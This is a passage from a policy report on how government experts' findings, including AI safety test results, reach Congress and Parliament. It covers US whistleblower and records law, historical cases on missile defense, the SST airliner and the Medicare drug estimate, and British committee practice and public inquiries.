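The quickest route may be for an evaluator to call a committee. Scharf's sign-off rule applies to appearances before a committee, and an evaluator who phones committee staff from home is not appearing on the department's behalf. 5 U.S.C. 7211 protects the right to make that call but contains no penalty for an official who interferes.

Congress's annual spending laws have for many years barred the use of federal money to pay an official who prevents or tries to prevent an employee from communicating with Congress. GAO decides whether someone has broken the rule. It found violations after officials silenced Medicare's chief actuary and, in 2016, after housing officials obstructed a committee's interview with a regional director. But GAO cannot dock anyone's pay, and the official's own department has to recover the money. The Justice Department also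 maintains that Congress cannot authorize employees to hand over privileged material against the president's wishes.

The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids an agency to fire or demote an employee for revealing what the employee reasonably believes is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If an official read the testers' warning about a model and lawfully allowed its release anyway, a tester who objected would be protected only if they could show that the decision created such a danger. A 2012 amendment helps more when someone tampers with the evaluation. It protects employees who report an effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" technical information, if they reasonably believe the effort will lead to one of the harms listed above.

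Classified results are riskier to disclose. The act protects an employee who gives Congress classified information only if the information was classified by the head of an agency outside the intelligence community and does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. It therefore does not protect an employee who gives Congress test results that the National Security Agency has classified. An evaluator who has such results is safer going to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints.

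Intelligence employees have a separate channel for reporting an "urgent concern" to Congress. They take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence, on OLC's advice, withheld a complaint about Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and Congress received it after a public outcry. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its civilian testers would not normally qualify for this channel, even when they work on intelligence material.

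These laws do more to compensate people for retaliation than to prevent it. An evaluator who loses a job or a security clearance may spend years trying to get it back. Employees of outside testing firms have similar protection when they tell a member of Congress about certain kinds of misconduct on a federal contract, but their employer could still lose the contract.

### The Commerce Department's integrity policy

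In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a scientific integrity policy that barred political appointees from suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. Evaluators could cite this rule if a superior pressured them, but the department removed it on 19 August 2026 without announcing the change, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The revision also dropped "protection from inappropriate influence" from the hallmarks of scientific integrity. The revised policy applies to every agency in the department, including NIST and therefore CAISSI.

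NPR's sources were mostly worried about statistics, because the Census Bureau had published an unsigned report on noncitizen voting the day before. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the bureau, called the deletion "a major change". Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users said the new procedure for investigating violations leaves room to pressure staff. The department did not respond to NPR.

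The old wording gave weak protection. After the Dorian episode, a review found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's integrity policy. The Senate later confirmed him to run the agency, though the finding was on the record when senators voted. If someone changes an evaluator's score for political reasons, the evaluator can still rely on the 2012 amendment, but has to show serious harm as well as the interference.

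### Chatbots and White House records

These routes work only if someone has kept the records. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep theirs. An employee who willfully destroys them can go to prison for up to three years, as House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats reminded one agency in November. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 applies to the White House.

Two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, argued in a letter to Trump on 28 October that the Presidential Records Act covers conversations with AI chatbots (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). *Time* had reported that Trump spent hours in December 2025 consulting Grok, including on how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured him weeks later, but no evidence has emerged that the chatbot influenced the decision. Raskin and Garcia rely on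 the act's definition of presidential records, which includes documentary material that the president or his advisers "created or received" in the course of official duties. Aides create the prompts and receive the answers, so the argument seems sound for official business. This could matter for AI safety decisions too. If an aide asked a chatbot to summarize a CAISSI evaluation and read only the summary, the conversation might be the best record of what the aide knew.

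Raskin and Garcia asked for a briefing by 11 November. According to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*, a White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. The Straits Times' *House Democrat targets Trump family and top officials* reported that Scharf turned away the Democrats' requests on 18 November and said they would not carry over into the new Congress. Raskin and Garcia will therefore have to ask again in January.

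The official's assurance depends on what the White House thinks the law requires. On 1 April, OLC declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and told the president he need not comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. Judge Bates disagreed in May and ordered most White House staff to keep following the act. IBTimes UK's *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?* reported that he left Trump out of the order because courts generally cannot direct a president's official conduct. The order therefore covers an aide's chatbot conversations, but may not cover Trump's own session with Grok unless he passed the record to his staff. Appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer hard on 16 October, according to *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026).

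Even if the act remains in force, it mainly preserves records for later. The president controls them while in office. After January 2029, a committee can request the records it needs from the National Archives, subject to claims of privilege. The public has to wait five years, or up to 12 for confidential advice.

A chatbot's vendor may also hold a copy. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reported that Raskin and Garcia asked whether vendors can keep or read what White House staff type. A committee could subpoena a vendor in 2027, though Trump's November order to federal contractors might hinder this.

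## Three cases in which Congress was not told what the experts had found

For most of the AI decisions of 2026, outsiders cannot compare what the testers wrote with what officials said about it. They can for three older disputes, over a missile defense system, a supersonic airliner and a drug benefit for the elderly, because the experts' work eventually became public.

Much of the evidence on the missile system and the airliner comes from *Advice and Dissent*, a book by the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974). They studied several national disputes over technology and found that officials had ignored or publicly misrepresented important technical advice in every one. They chose disputes that had already become public controversies, and they admired the scientists who went public, so the book cannot show how often this happens. But they worked largely from hearing transcripts and letters,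 which anyone can check.

### Missile defense, 1967 to 1970

In the 1950s, the US Army began asking to deploy interceptors against nuclear missiles. Each year a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a forerunner of today's PCAST, assessed the Army's latest design. The IBM physicist Richard Garwin, who sat on the panel throughout, recalled in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012) that it gave the president much the same answer every time: an enemy could defeat the system with countermeasures, or send more warheads than it could stop.

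By 1967 the military chiefs and leading senators were demanding a system anyway, and Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make its absence a campaign issue. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed the system and brought every former presidential science adviser and every past and present head of Pentagon research to the White House to tell President Johnson what they thought. All except John Foster, then head of Pentagon research, argued against deployment, but they did not persuade Johnson.

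On 18 September McNamara announced a "light" system to stop a small Chinese attack. In the same speech he argued against a heavy system to stop a Soviet one, and named seven eminent scientists who had unanimously advised against it. They had, but according to *Advising or Legitimizing*, the part of Primack and von Hippel's book that covers the episode, six of the seven had also opposed the light system. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser and one of the seven, said in an interview published as The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* that the group had opposed the smaller system too "as far as I recall", some more vigorously than others, and that McNamara had misused their position. Members of Congress who read the speech would naturally have assumed that the scientists did not object to the light system, which Congress was about to be asked to fund.

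Congress was slow to hear from the system's opponents. The Senate Armed Services Committee called none to its 1968 hearings. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, then set up a subcommittee under Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee. In March 1969 its witnesses included two former presidential science advisers, the first head of Pentagon research, and Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had advised the government on strategic weapons for years. They testified that even Chinese missiles could get through and that deployment might set off an arms race with the Soviet Union.

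Nixon, now president, announced a modified version called Safeguard that same month. It used much the same equipment but moved the sites away from cities, and was mainly meant to protect American missile silos. Nixon's officials then tried to show that scientists supported the system, and Fulbright kept asking them which scientists they meant.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird promised a list of independent scientists and sent eight names. Gore invited four, one of whom declined because his opinions "would be dangerously unqualified". The other three endorsed Safeguard but did not try to rebut the technical objections. Gordon MacDonald's endorsement was so lukewarm that Gore compared his conclusion to that of a witness who had just testified against deployment.

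Laird's deputy, David Packard, had run the review that produced Safeguard. When Fulbright asked whom he had consulted outside the Pentagon, Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist. Panofsky testified two days later that he had not advised on the review. He said that he and Packard had run into each other at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought the decision unwise. The Pentagon later conceded, in answer to written questions, that it had consulted PSAC three days after Nixon announced the decision.

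On 4 June 1970, when the administration wanted money for more sites, John Foster told Gore's subcommittee that he had gathered a group of scientists, including opponents of Safeguard, and asked them to put politics aside and judge whether the equipment would do what the department wanted. He said they had reported that it would. He named some of the scientists, but the department refused to hand over their report because it was confidential.

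Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and one of those Foster had named, wrote to Gore the next day. He said Foster's remarks indicated that "we made recommendations that in fact we did not make". Marvin Goldberger, another member, wrote a similar letter. Both testified at the end of June, and Goldberger called Safeguard "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any angle.

The Pentagon released the panel's report on 24 July. The panel's chairman was Lawrence O'Neill, whose research institute worked on missile defense contracts. The panel believed that the country could devise a more cost-effective way to defend the silos than the next phase of Safeguard. Its members had not reached a consensus on defending the population against a Chinese attack. Foster had offered the panel's verdict as an answer to the critics but left out its main reservation. He could perhaps have defended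 his words, since a system can work and still be poor value.

The disclosures did not stop Safeguard. The Senate had approved the first two sites in 1969 only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie, and in August 1970, less than three weeks after the O'Neill report came out, it voted 52–47 against an amendment to halt expansion. Wiesner, who opposed the system, told The Harvard Crimson that the public fight had still held the cost to a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion. His figure is a guess, and some of the saving must have come from the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such systems. The United States finished one site and shut it down within months.

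Supporters of missile defense complained that its opponents had misled Congress too. Albert Wohlstetter, a prominent nuclear strategist, asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine the testimony, and in 1971 a committee of the society found serious errors in the opponents' calculations. In *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), the Federation of American Scientists attacked the society for getting involved. In *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971), the opponents replied that many of their figures came from the administration, which had released information that was "incorrect or incomplete". If so, the secrecy had damaged the testimony on both sides. The opponents still should have said how much their conclusions depended on the government's figures.

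### The supersonic airliner, 1969 to 1971

The government had been funding the development of a supersonic airliner, usually called the SST, since 1963. By 1969 Boeing's design weighed more than twice the original target. *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, describes how the plane would also produce a louder sonic boom than President Kennedy had planned for. Nixon asked for a new review and received two that spring.

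A committee of senior officials from several departments produced one review. Its working panels doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets and reported that a very high percentage of people would find the boom intolerable. The other review came from a panel of outside experts under Garwin, whom Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had asked to help with an independent assessment. The panel recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing government support.

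Nixon decided in September 1969 to go ahead. He said he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport, which was a political judgement he was entitled to make. But the administration tried to keep both reviews secret while it asked Congress for the money.

Henry Reuss, a Wisconsin Democrat, pressed for and obtained the officials' review that autumn. It made almost no difference at first, and Congress passed the 1969 funding by the usual wide margin. Reuss then asked for the Garwin report. DuBridge replied on 3 April 1970 that he would not release it, and added that it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that it was highly critical of the program, although the panel had told the president to cancel the program. In May John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy assistant, also refused Reuss's request, saying the report contained opinions and recommendations prepared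 for the president.

DuBridge's view had changed as well. In March 1969 he had written to the chairman of the officials' review that it seemed best to avoid the aircraft's environmental problems. A year later Senator William Proxmire, another Wisconsin Democrat, wrote to ask each member of that review whether they had learned anything since to change their minds. All but DuBridge said their views were substantially the same. He wrote that he now shared the president's faith that industry would solve the problems. He told one congressman, "I am a soldier." Proxmire was clever to ask for the officials' present opinions, because he could do so without obtaining any confidential document.

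Garwin had not volunteered to testify, but three committees invited him in 1970 after DuBridge mentioned Garwin's report in public. He described how the Federal Aviation Administration had relaxed Boeing's specifications each time the company missed them. He also calculated that one SST would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets that met the noise limit for ordinary aircraft. Department of Transportation officials disputed the figure, but their technical witnesses agreed with him. Garwin did not tell the committees what his panel had told the president. He later told a reporter that he still did not feel free to discuss the study, but that he had told the committees everything he had to say about the aircraft.

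Russell Train, who had served on the officials' review and now chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, was the only senior official to dissent publicly. In May 1970 he testified about airport noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. That month the House approved the money by 176 votes to 172. The Senate voted 52–41 against it in December, and both chambers ended the program in March 1971.

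Others helped besides the expert witnesses. Conservation groups had made the SST an issue in the 1970 elections. William Shurcliff, a physicist who ran a league against the sonic boom from his home in Massachusetts, had sent newspapers press releases and maps for years. Primack and von Hippel thought he was perhaps the most effective of the scientists involved, and he used only public information.

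### Soucie v. David

Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and Lloyd Tupling of the Sierra Club had meanwhile sued for the Garwin report under the Freedom of Information Act. The trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the act did not apply because DuBridge's Office of Science and Technology was part of the president's own staff and the report was a presidential document.

The appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling on 13 April 1971. In *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr.*, Bazelon (1971) accepted that an office that only advised the president might count as part of his staff. But the science office also had to evaluate other agencies' research programs, a duty Congress had originally created partly to inform itself. Chief Judge Bazelon added that when the House let Kennedy set up the office in 1962, a House committee had expected the new director to be available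 for questioning.

Evaluating the SST was the sort of work the office existed to do, so Bazelon held that the report was an agency record even though the president had asked for it. The same reasoning would help anyone trying to obtain a safety evaluation that the White House has asked an agency to carry out.

Winning that point did not entitle the two men to the whole report. Bazelon treated the outside experts' report like an internal agency memo, so the government could still withhold its recommendations but generally had to release plain facts. He sent the case back for the trial judge to go through the report. If the judge had done so, the environmentalists might have received the noise figures but not the recommendation to cancel, which mattered most.

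Edward David, who had replaced DuBridge, released the entire report on 17 August instead. In a letter that Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971) printed in full, he said that continued litigation would feed the impression that the government was hiding facts. He also pointed out that other reviews had recommended going ahead with the program. The program had ended five months earlier, so the report could no longer harm it. The trial judge dismissed the lawsuit on 30 August.

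A second judge on the appeals panel, Malcolm Wilkey, agreed with the result but thought the lawsuit had been unnecessary. He wrote that Congress could call any member of the Garwin panel and ask for his views on any aspect of the SST. The only thing a committee should not ask was exactly what the panel had advised the president. Wilkey made an exception for White House staff, who by tradition did not appear before Congress. His opinion does not bind other judges, but it is a useful statement of how much an outside adviser can tell Congress, from a judge who took presidential secrecy seriously.

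Wilkey was less convincing when he said that neither Congress nor the public was being denied the facts. Senators learned from Garwin's testimony what one well-informed physicist thought, but not that the president's own panel had told him to cancel the project. That recommendation was also a fact, and DuBridge's letter had obscured it.

### Whether a confidential adviser may object in public

Garwin had publicly opposed a program on which he had advised the president in confidence. Scientists disagreed about whether an adviser should do that, and many thought it disloyal.

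*The Advisor's Dilemma*, Primack and von Hippel's chapter on the question, sets out the usual defenses of silence. One is that an adviser resembles a lawyer, who does not argue against a client in public. The two physicists reply that this treats Congress and the public, whom the government is supposed to serve, as the opposing side. Another is that voters elect the president to make the decision, so an adviser's duty ends once the president is well informed. They reply that citizens cannot judge the decision if officials misdescribe the facts behind it.

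A more practical defense is that an adviser who goes public loses access and is replaced by somebody more compliant. Primack and von Hippel thought that advisers overestimate their future influence and hold back until nobody wants their advice. They were probably partly right, but the missile case also supports the defense. Confidential advice helped persuade three presidents to delay deployment for most of a decade. It failed in 1967 because the politics had changed, and the advisers had little reason to take their case elsewhere before then.

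Wiesner told The Harvard Crimson that as Kennedy's full-time science adviser he was an assistant to the president, so he could not oppose him and did not intend to. He thought a part-time member of PSAC had much less of an obligation. On this view, DuBridge had to support the SST or resign, while Garwin was free to speak. It would not excuse DuBridge's letter to Reuss.

The Operations Research Society had stricter guidelines. It told analysts to report a study's results only to the organization that had paid for it, unless that organization specifically allowed wider disclosure. Under that rule, Drell could not have corrected John Foster without the Pentagon's permission.

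PSAC members worried about the same question during the missile hearings and, according to Garwin, asked DuBridge whether they should resign before testifying. DuBridge consulted Nixon and reported that they should stay, because Congress ought to have their personal views. This is hard to reconcile with *Advising or Legitimizing*, which says that in 1969 the administration asked most members to keep their opposition to themselves and offered only one member, MacDonald, as a witness. Garwin was there, but he was recalling the events more than 40 years later. The White House may have given different instructions to members who asked and members who did not.

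Some of Nixon's staff resented the committee. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote on a memo about its missile work, "We must get PSAC out of strategy." Nixon abolished PSAC and the science office in early 1973. Garwin thought the conflict over missile defense had probably contributed, and he wrote in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* (2022) that his SST report "may have contributed" too. He is right to hedge, because the plan that abolished the science office also abolished two other White House bodies, so Nixon was partly just cutting his staff. But advisers at the time could easily have concluded that they had lost their place because of public opposition, and a president who wants quiet advisers has an interest in letting them think so.

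### The Medicare estimate, 2003 to 2004

Unlike Garwin and Drell, who had other jobs to go back to, Richard Foster was a career government employee. He was the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some disabled people. In 2003 President George W. Bush wanted Congress to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare. The plan was to spend no more than $400 billion over ten years, and a group of conservative House Republicans had said they would oppose anything more expensive.

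The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, estimated that the final bill would cost $395 billion. In June 2003 Richard Foster calculated that an early Senate version would cost $551 billion, and he later estimated the cost of the law that passed at $534 billion. He finished that last estimate in December, after the vote, but for months his earlier work had indicated a cost well above $400 billion.

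Congress had tried to protect the chief actuary's independence with a 1997 law that allows the government to remove the actuary only for cause. The lawmakers who wrote it made clear that they expected the actuary to answer committees' questions. In June 2003 Democratic staff on the House Ways and Means Committee asked Foster for some of his analysis. Thomas Scully, who ran the agency, told him not to send it, and one of Scully's aides warned him by email that the consequences of insubordination would be extremely severe. Foster thought about resigning but stayed, and he did not send the analysis.

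The House passed the final bill on 22 November 2003 by 220 votes to 215, after Republican leaders held the vote open for almost three hours to find a majority. If three supporters had switched sides, it would have failed. Bush signed it on 8 December. Less than two months later, the administration announced the $534 billion figure because it needed a cost estimate for its new budget.

In March 2004 Foster described the threats to a reporter and then testified to the Ways and Means Committee. He said he had given some of his estimates to the White House, including to Douglas Badger, Bush's health policy adviser. Badger could therefore have told the committee what the White House knew before the vote, and whether anyone there had wanted the figures withheld.

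Democrats asked Badger and Scully to testify on 1 April. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, refused on Badger's behalf, citing the practice that White House staff do not testify to Congress. Scully did not appear either, and the committee's Republican majority voted down a motion to subpoena them. Badger was a special assistant to the president, two ranks below a full assistant, so his claim to immunity would have been much weaker than a chief of staff's, but no judge ever had to consider it. That same week Bush agreed to let Condoleezza Rice, a far closer adviser, testify in public to the commission investigating the attacks of September 2001, as victims' families had been urging.

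Investigators and government lawyers agreed more about what had happened than about whether it was legal. The health department's inspector general found in July 2004 that Scully had threatened to discipline Foster, but had the authority to withhold the estimates and had committed no crime. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had already concluded that Foster's superiors could control what he sent to Congress. Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service thought the order had probably broken federal law. In September, GAO found that Scully's threats had violated a ban in spending law on silencing employees, and that the department should recover part of his salary. Scully had left the government the previous December. The department disputed GAO's findings, and no court ruled on the dispute.

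None of these findings affected the law, and the drug benefit ended up costing less than either Foster or the budget office had estimated. In November 2003, members of Congress did not know that both estimates were too high. They also did not know that the government's two best-placed forecasters seriously disagreed about a figure that some members had said would decide their votes. Similarly, a safety tester who warns that an AI model is dangerous may turn out to be mistaken, but Congress would still have good reason to want the warning before it acts.

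### How Congress found out

Congress learned the truth fastest when officials named the experts they were relying on. Panofsky took two days to correct Packard, and Drell took one day to correct John Foster. Primack and von Hippel found that, in all the disputes they studied, advisers directly contradicted officials only when an official had misquoted them by name. An official who cites "our experts" is much less likely to be contradicted, because no particular person feels obliged to object. Fulbright's habit of asking for names was probably the most useful thing anyone did in the missile hearings, and it would work just as well when an official says "the evaluators" were comfortable with a model's release.

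The airliner case took longer because nobody had publicly attributed to Garwin views he had not expressed. DuBridge had misdescribed the report in a letter to one congressman, and Garwin responded by giving his own analysis. Senators heard his opinion before they voted, but Congress did not see his panel's recommendation until more than two years after the panel made it.

In the Medicare case, Congress got the figure only after it had passed the law. Scully could threaten Richard Foster's job, whereas Garwin, Drell and Panofsky risked losing their access to the White House but not their salaries. A PCAST member who misses a few meetings is in much the same position as those three. The Commerce Department's AI evaluators could lose their jobs, as Foster could, and they lack the for-cause protection that Congress had given him.

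In all three cases, officials released the documents once secrecy no longer helped them. The Pentagon published the O'Neill report after two of the panel's members had already described it, David published the Garwin report after the program had ended, and the Bush administration published its $534 billion estimate because it had to write a budget. No court or subpoena forced any of these releases, and Badger never told the committee what the White House had known.

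## Advisers before parliaments and inquiries in Britain and the European Union

Badger did not appear because White House staff customarily do not testify. Britain has no such custom, and a committee of either house of Parliament can summon the prime minister's closest adviser or a junior government scientist. But officials who appear speak for a minister, who decides how much they may say.

### Officials who speak for ministers

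The government's guidance for these witnesses is called the Osmotherly Rules, after Edward Osmotherly, the civil servant who drafted an early version in 1980. Under the current version, the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), civil servants testify "on behalf of their Ministers and under their directions". The reasoning is that Parliament can hold a minister responsible for a policy, and civil servants must also serve the next government, so they should not take sides. They may explain what a policy is, why the government adopted it and how well it has worked, but should not offer personal opinions on it.

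When a committee asks for an official by name, the minister is normally expected to agree. The minister can instead propose somebody else or offer to attend in the official's place. If the committee insists, it can order the official to attend, but the official still answers under the minister's instructions.

Richard Vize pointed out in Civil Service World that the Rules are a government document that Parliament has not endorsed. The House of Lords' Constitution Committee, in *The accountability of civil servants*, described them as guidance to civil servants "and no more". A committee is free to ask whatever it likes, but the witness will probably still follow the Rules to protect their career.

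The Rules are strictest about advice. Officials should avoid discussing the merits of alternative policies, "including their advice to Ministers". If a committee presses them, they should reply that the question is for the minister and that they have no authority to go further. So a government scientist could tell a committee how an AI model performed in a test, but not that the testers had urged the minister to oppose its release. The committee can ask the minister, who can also decline to answer. British courts stay out of disputes between committees and ministers, so the committee's only remedy is political. An American agency that withholds advice, by contrast, must eventually claim a privilege, which a judge may review.

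In some respects the Rules are more generous than American practice. Classification alone does not justify withholding information from a committee, though the responsible minister must personally approve the release of anything marked secret or top secret. Departments may not discipline an official for giving evidence, and the Commons could treat doing so as contempt. The official in charge of a major government project may also tell a committee that a minister's intervention affected the project's cost or timing, and what the official had advised. No comparable exception covers AI testing, but this one shows that British governments can accept some disclosure of advice.

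Departments should not withhold anything from a committee that they would have to release under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 35 of the act lets them withhold information about policymaking if the public interest favors secrecy, but once the government has made a decision, the section no longer covers statistics that informed it. Those statistics could arguably include test scores. A separate, absolute exemption covers anything from the intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and could apply to much of the government's work on AI and hacking.

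### Dominic Cummings and the limits of a summons

British parliamentary committees can "send for persons, papers and records", but only the full house can punish someone who refuses. The Commons last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned a non-member in 1880. Ignoring a committee's summons is not a crime, unlike ignoring a congressional subpoena in the United States.

In 2018 the Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport wanted to question Dominic Cummings, who had run the official campaign to leave the European Union, for its inquiry into "fake news". According to Kingsley Napley's *Select Committees and your right to silence* (2021), he told the chairman that he would not come "regardless of how many letters you send", citing possible criminal investigations into the campaign. The committee ordered him to attend, and he did not. In June the full House ordered him to agree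 to a date, and he ignored that order too.

The Committee of Privileges' *Conduct of Mr Dominic Cummings* (2019) found him in contempt for both refusals. The Herald reported that the committee acknowledged that the strongest penalty it could recommend was an admonishment. On 2 April 2019 the Commons debated the penalty, a resolution that the clerk of the House would send to him (Parallel Parliament, 2019). Less than four months later he became chief adviser to the new prime minister, Boris Johnson. The Committee of Privileges has since proposed a law that would make it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse.

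The Commons can punish its own members more severely than outsiders. In June 2023 the same committee found that Johnson had deliberately misled the House about parties in Downing Street during the pandemic, and he gave up his seat before it could recommend a suspension. A minister who misstates expert advice therefore has more to lose than an outsider who refuses to appear.

Cummings was a very willing witness after he fell out with Johnson. In May 2021 he spent about seven hours telling two Commons committees how the government had handled Covid-19, including much of what he and others had advised. The Rules also apply to former officials, but nobody stopped him. The committees' chairmen later said that his most serious allegations about the health secretary, Matt Hancock, remained unproven because he had not sent the evidence he promised. In October 2026 he gave evidence to the Lords for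 the Constitution Committee's *The UK's constitutional safeguards* (2026). A committee can get testimony from a former adviser with a grievance without much power over him, but it still needs documents to check his account.

### The questioning of David Kelly

David Kelly was a biological weapons expert at the Ministry of Defence who had inspected Iraqi sites for the United Nations. In May 2003 he talked without permission to a BBC reporter, Andrew Gilligan, about the government's pre-invasion dossier on Iraq's weapons. Gilligan then reported that the government had "sexed up" the dossier and had probably known that its claim about weapons ready within 45 minutes was wrong. Kelly told his managers about the meeting but said he did not believe he was Gilligan's main source. On 8 July the ministry announced that an official had come forward, but did not name him. Its press officers then confirmed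 Kelly's name to reporters who guessed it.

The Commons Foreign Affairs Committee asked to see Kelly. Kevin Tebbit, the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, advised the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, to send him only to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which meets in private. Tebbit pointed out that Kelly had come forward voluntarily and was not on trial. Hoon sent him to both committees, since a refusal would have looked like a cover-up, but asked the Foreign Affairs Committee not to ask him about the dossier or Iraq's weapons in general.

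The televised hearing took place on 15 July. Kelly spoke so softly that staff switched off the fans, despite the heat, so that members could hear him. Andrew Mackinlay, a Labour member, told him he was "chaff", thrown up to divert the committee, and asked whether he felt like a fall guy. Another member read out remarks that Kelly had made to a different BBC journalist, and Kelly did not acknowledge them as his. The committee concluded that he was probably not Gilligan's source, although he was. Kelly took his own life two days after the hearing.

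The government asked a senior judge, Lord Hutton, to investigate Kelly's death. In his report of January 2004, Hutton criticized the ministry for not telling Kelly that its press office would confirm his name, but found that the government had not behaved dishonorably and that nobody could have foreseen the suicide. He accepted a psychiatrist's evidence that the main cause was probably a severe loss of self-esteem, because Kelly felt that people had lost trust in him and was dismayed at his exposure to the media. Hutton criticized the BBC much more heavily than the ministry, and did not blame the members of Parliament.

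The committee made poor use of Kelly as a witness, even leaving aside the hearing's effect on him. He was one of the country's best-informed people on whether the dossier exaggerated, but the committee spent most of the time asking whom he had met, partly because of the condition Hoon had set. Under Cabinet Office guidance, ministers should now think carefully before sending a named official whom a committee is likely to question about personal conduct, and should consider going themselves. An AI evaluator whom the government suspected of leaking a test result would be in much the same position as Kelly, and a committee would do better to ask for the result than to ask about the evaluator's contacts.

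Hutton also obtained evidence the Foreign Affairs Committee had failed to get. The government had refused that committee access to intelligence papers and to John Scarlett, who had overseen the drafting of the dossier. Scarlett testified to Hutton, as did the prime minister, Tony Blair, and Brian Jones, a defence intelligence analyst who had objected in writing before publication to how firmly the dossier stated some of its claims. The Intelligence and Security Committee found that the ministry had at first failed to tell it that any staff had objected in writing, and called this "unhelpful and potentially misleading".

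### Inquiries that can compel evidence

Hutton had no legal power to make anyone appear and took no evidence on oath. His witnesses came because Blair had promised that the government would cooperate. The chair of an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can order a person to testify or produce documents and can take evidence on oath. Ignoring an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime, and the High Court can enforce the order. The government can still argue that disclosure would harm the public interest. A minister also decides whether to set up an inquiry, chooses its chair and writes its terms of reference.

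The inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, established how far the power to demand documents reaches. In April 2023 she ordered the Cabinet Office to hand over Boris Johnson's notebooks and two years of his WhatsApp messages with a long list of ministers, officials and advisers. The Cabinet Office wanted to remove whatever it considered "unambiguously irrelevant" first, and took her to court when she refused.

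The High Court ruled for Hallett on 6 July 2023. The judges accepted that her order would bring in some irrelevant messages but held that it was still valid, because an inquiry has to be able to make informed guesses about where useful material might be. If the Cabinet Office thought a message was irrelevant, it could submit it and ask Hallett to agree, and she would return anything she did not need. The ruling lets the investigator, instead of the department under investigation, decide what is relevant. American committees have claimed the same right for decades but have not been able to enforce it quickly.

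The order could not recover messages that had already been lost. About 5,000 messages from Johnson's old phone, covering the first months of the pandemic, were never found. Rishi Sunak, who had been chancellor, said he had lost his messages when he changed phones.

The inquiry also obtained the private notes of Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who wrote them most evenings to clear his head and never meant anyone else to see them. They describe a prime minister who struggled with graphs and statistics, and a chaotic Downing Street. The inquiry could use the notes to compare ministers' recollections with what an adviser had recorded on the same day. In November 2023 Vallance testified under oath that the scientists had not known about Sunak's plan to subsidize restaurant meals until the government announced it. Sunak's written statement had said he did not recall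 scientists raising concerns about the scheme; the two accounts could both be true, since nobody had consulted the scientists.

Vallance's evening notes give one person's view, and he conceded that some entries recorded a passing mood. But a committee taking evidence under the Osmotherly Rules would almost never see notes like these.

Minutes are a less intrusive record. Vallance co-chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brought together government and outside experts. At the start of the pandemic the government kept SAGE's membership and minutes secret while ministers repeatedly said they were following the science. After complaints from scientists and members of Parliament, it released the names of most participants in early May 2020 and the minutes at the end of the month. The minutes usually gave the group's agreed view without recording who had argued for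 what.

On 21 September 2020 SAGE recommended considering a package of measures that included a short lockdown, but Johnson chose milder restrictions. The minutes came out on 12 October, a few hours after he had announced a new system of local rules. The next day the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for a short lockdown. Johnson was entitled to weigh the economic damage and decide against one, but once the minutes were public he had to defend the decision as his own. The three-week delay had given him time to consider the advice in private. A similar delay might suit advice on an AI model, though three weeks is a long time if the model is already on sale.

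The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that before the pandemic ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough, and that advisers had too little freedom to disagree. It recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge the government's assumptions. The second report, in November 2025, more than five years after the first lockdown, judged that SAGE had produced good advice at great speed, but that the government had not given it clear objectives. Without knowing what ministers want to achieve, scientists can say how a measure would affect infections but not whether it is the right one.

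The Public Office (Accountability) Bill is often called the Hillsborough Law, after a 1989 stadium disaster that the police lied about. As introduced in September 2025, it would require public bodies and officials to tell inquiries, inquests and certain other investigations what they know without waiting to be asked. Deliberate or reckless failure to do so would carry up to two years in prison. The bill would also create an offence of seriously misleading the public. The duty in that version does not cover ordinary committee hearings, so it would be more useful to an inquiry after an AI disaster than to a committee working to prevent one. In January 2026 ministers postponed a Commons debate on the bill after bereaved families objected to how the duty would apply to the intelligence services.

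### Who answers for the AI Security Institute

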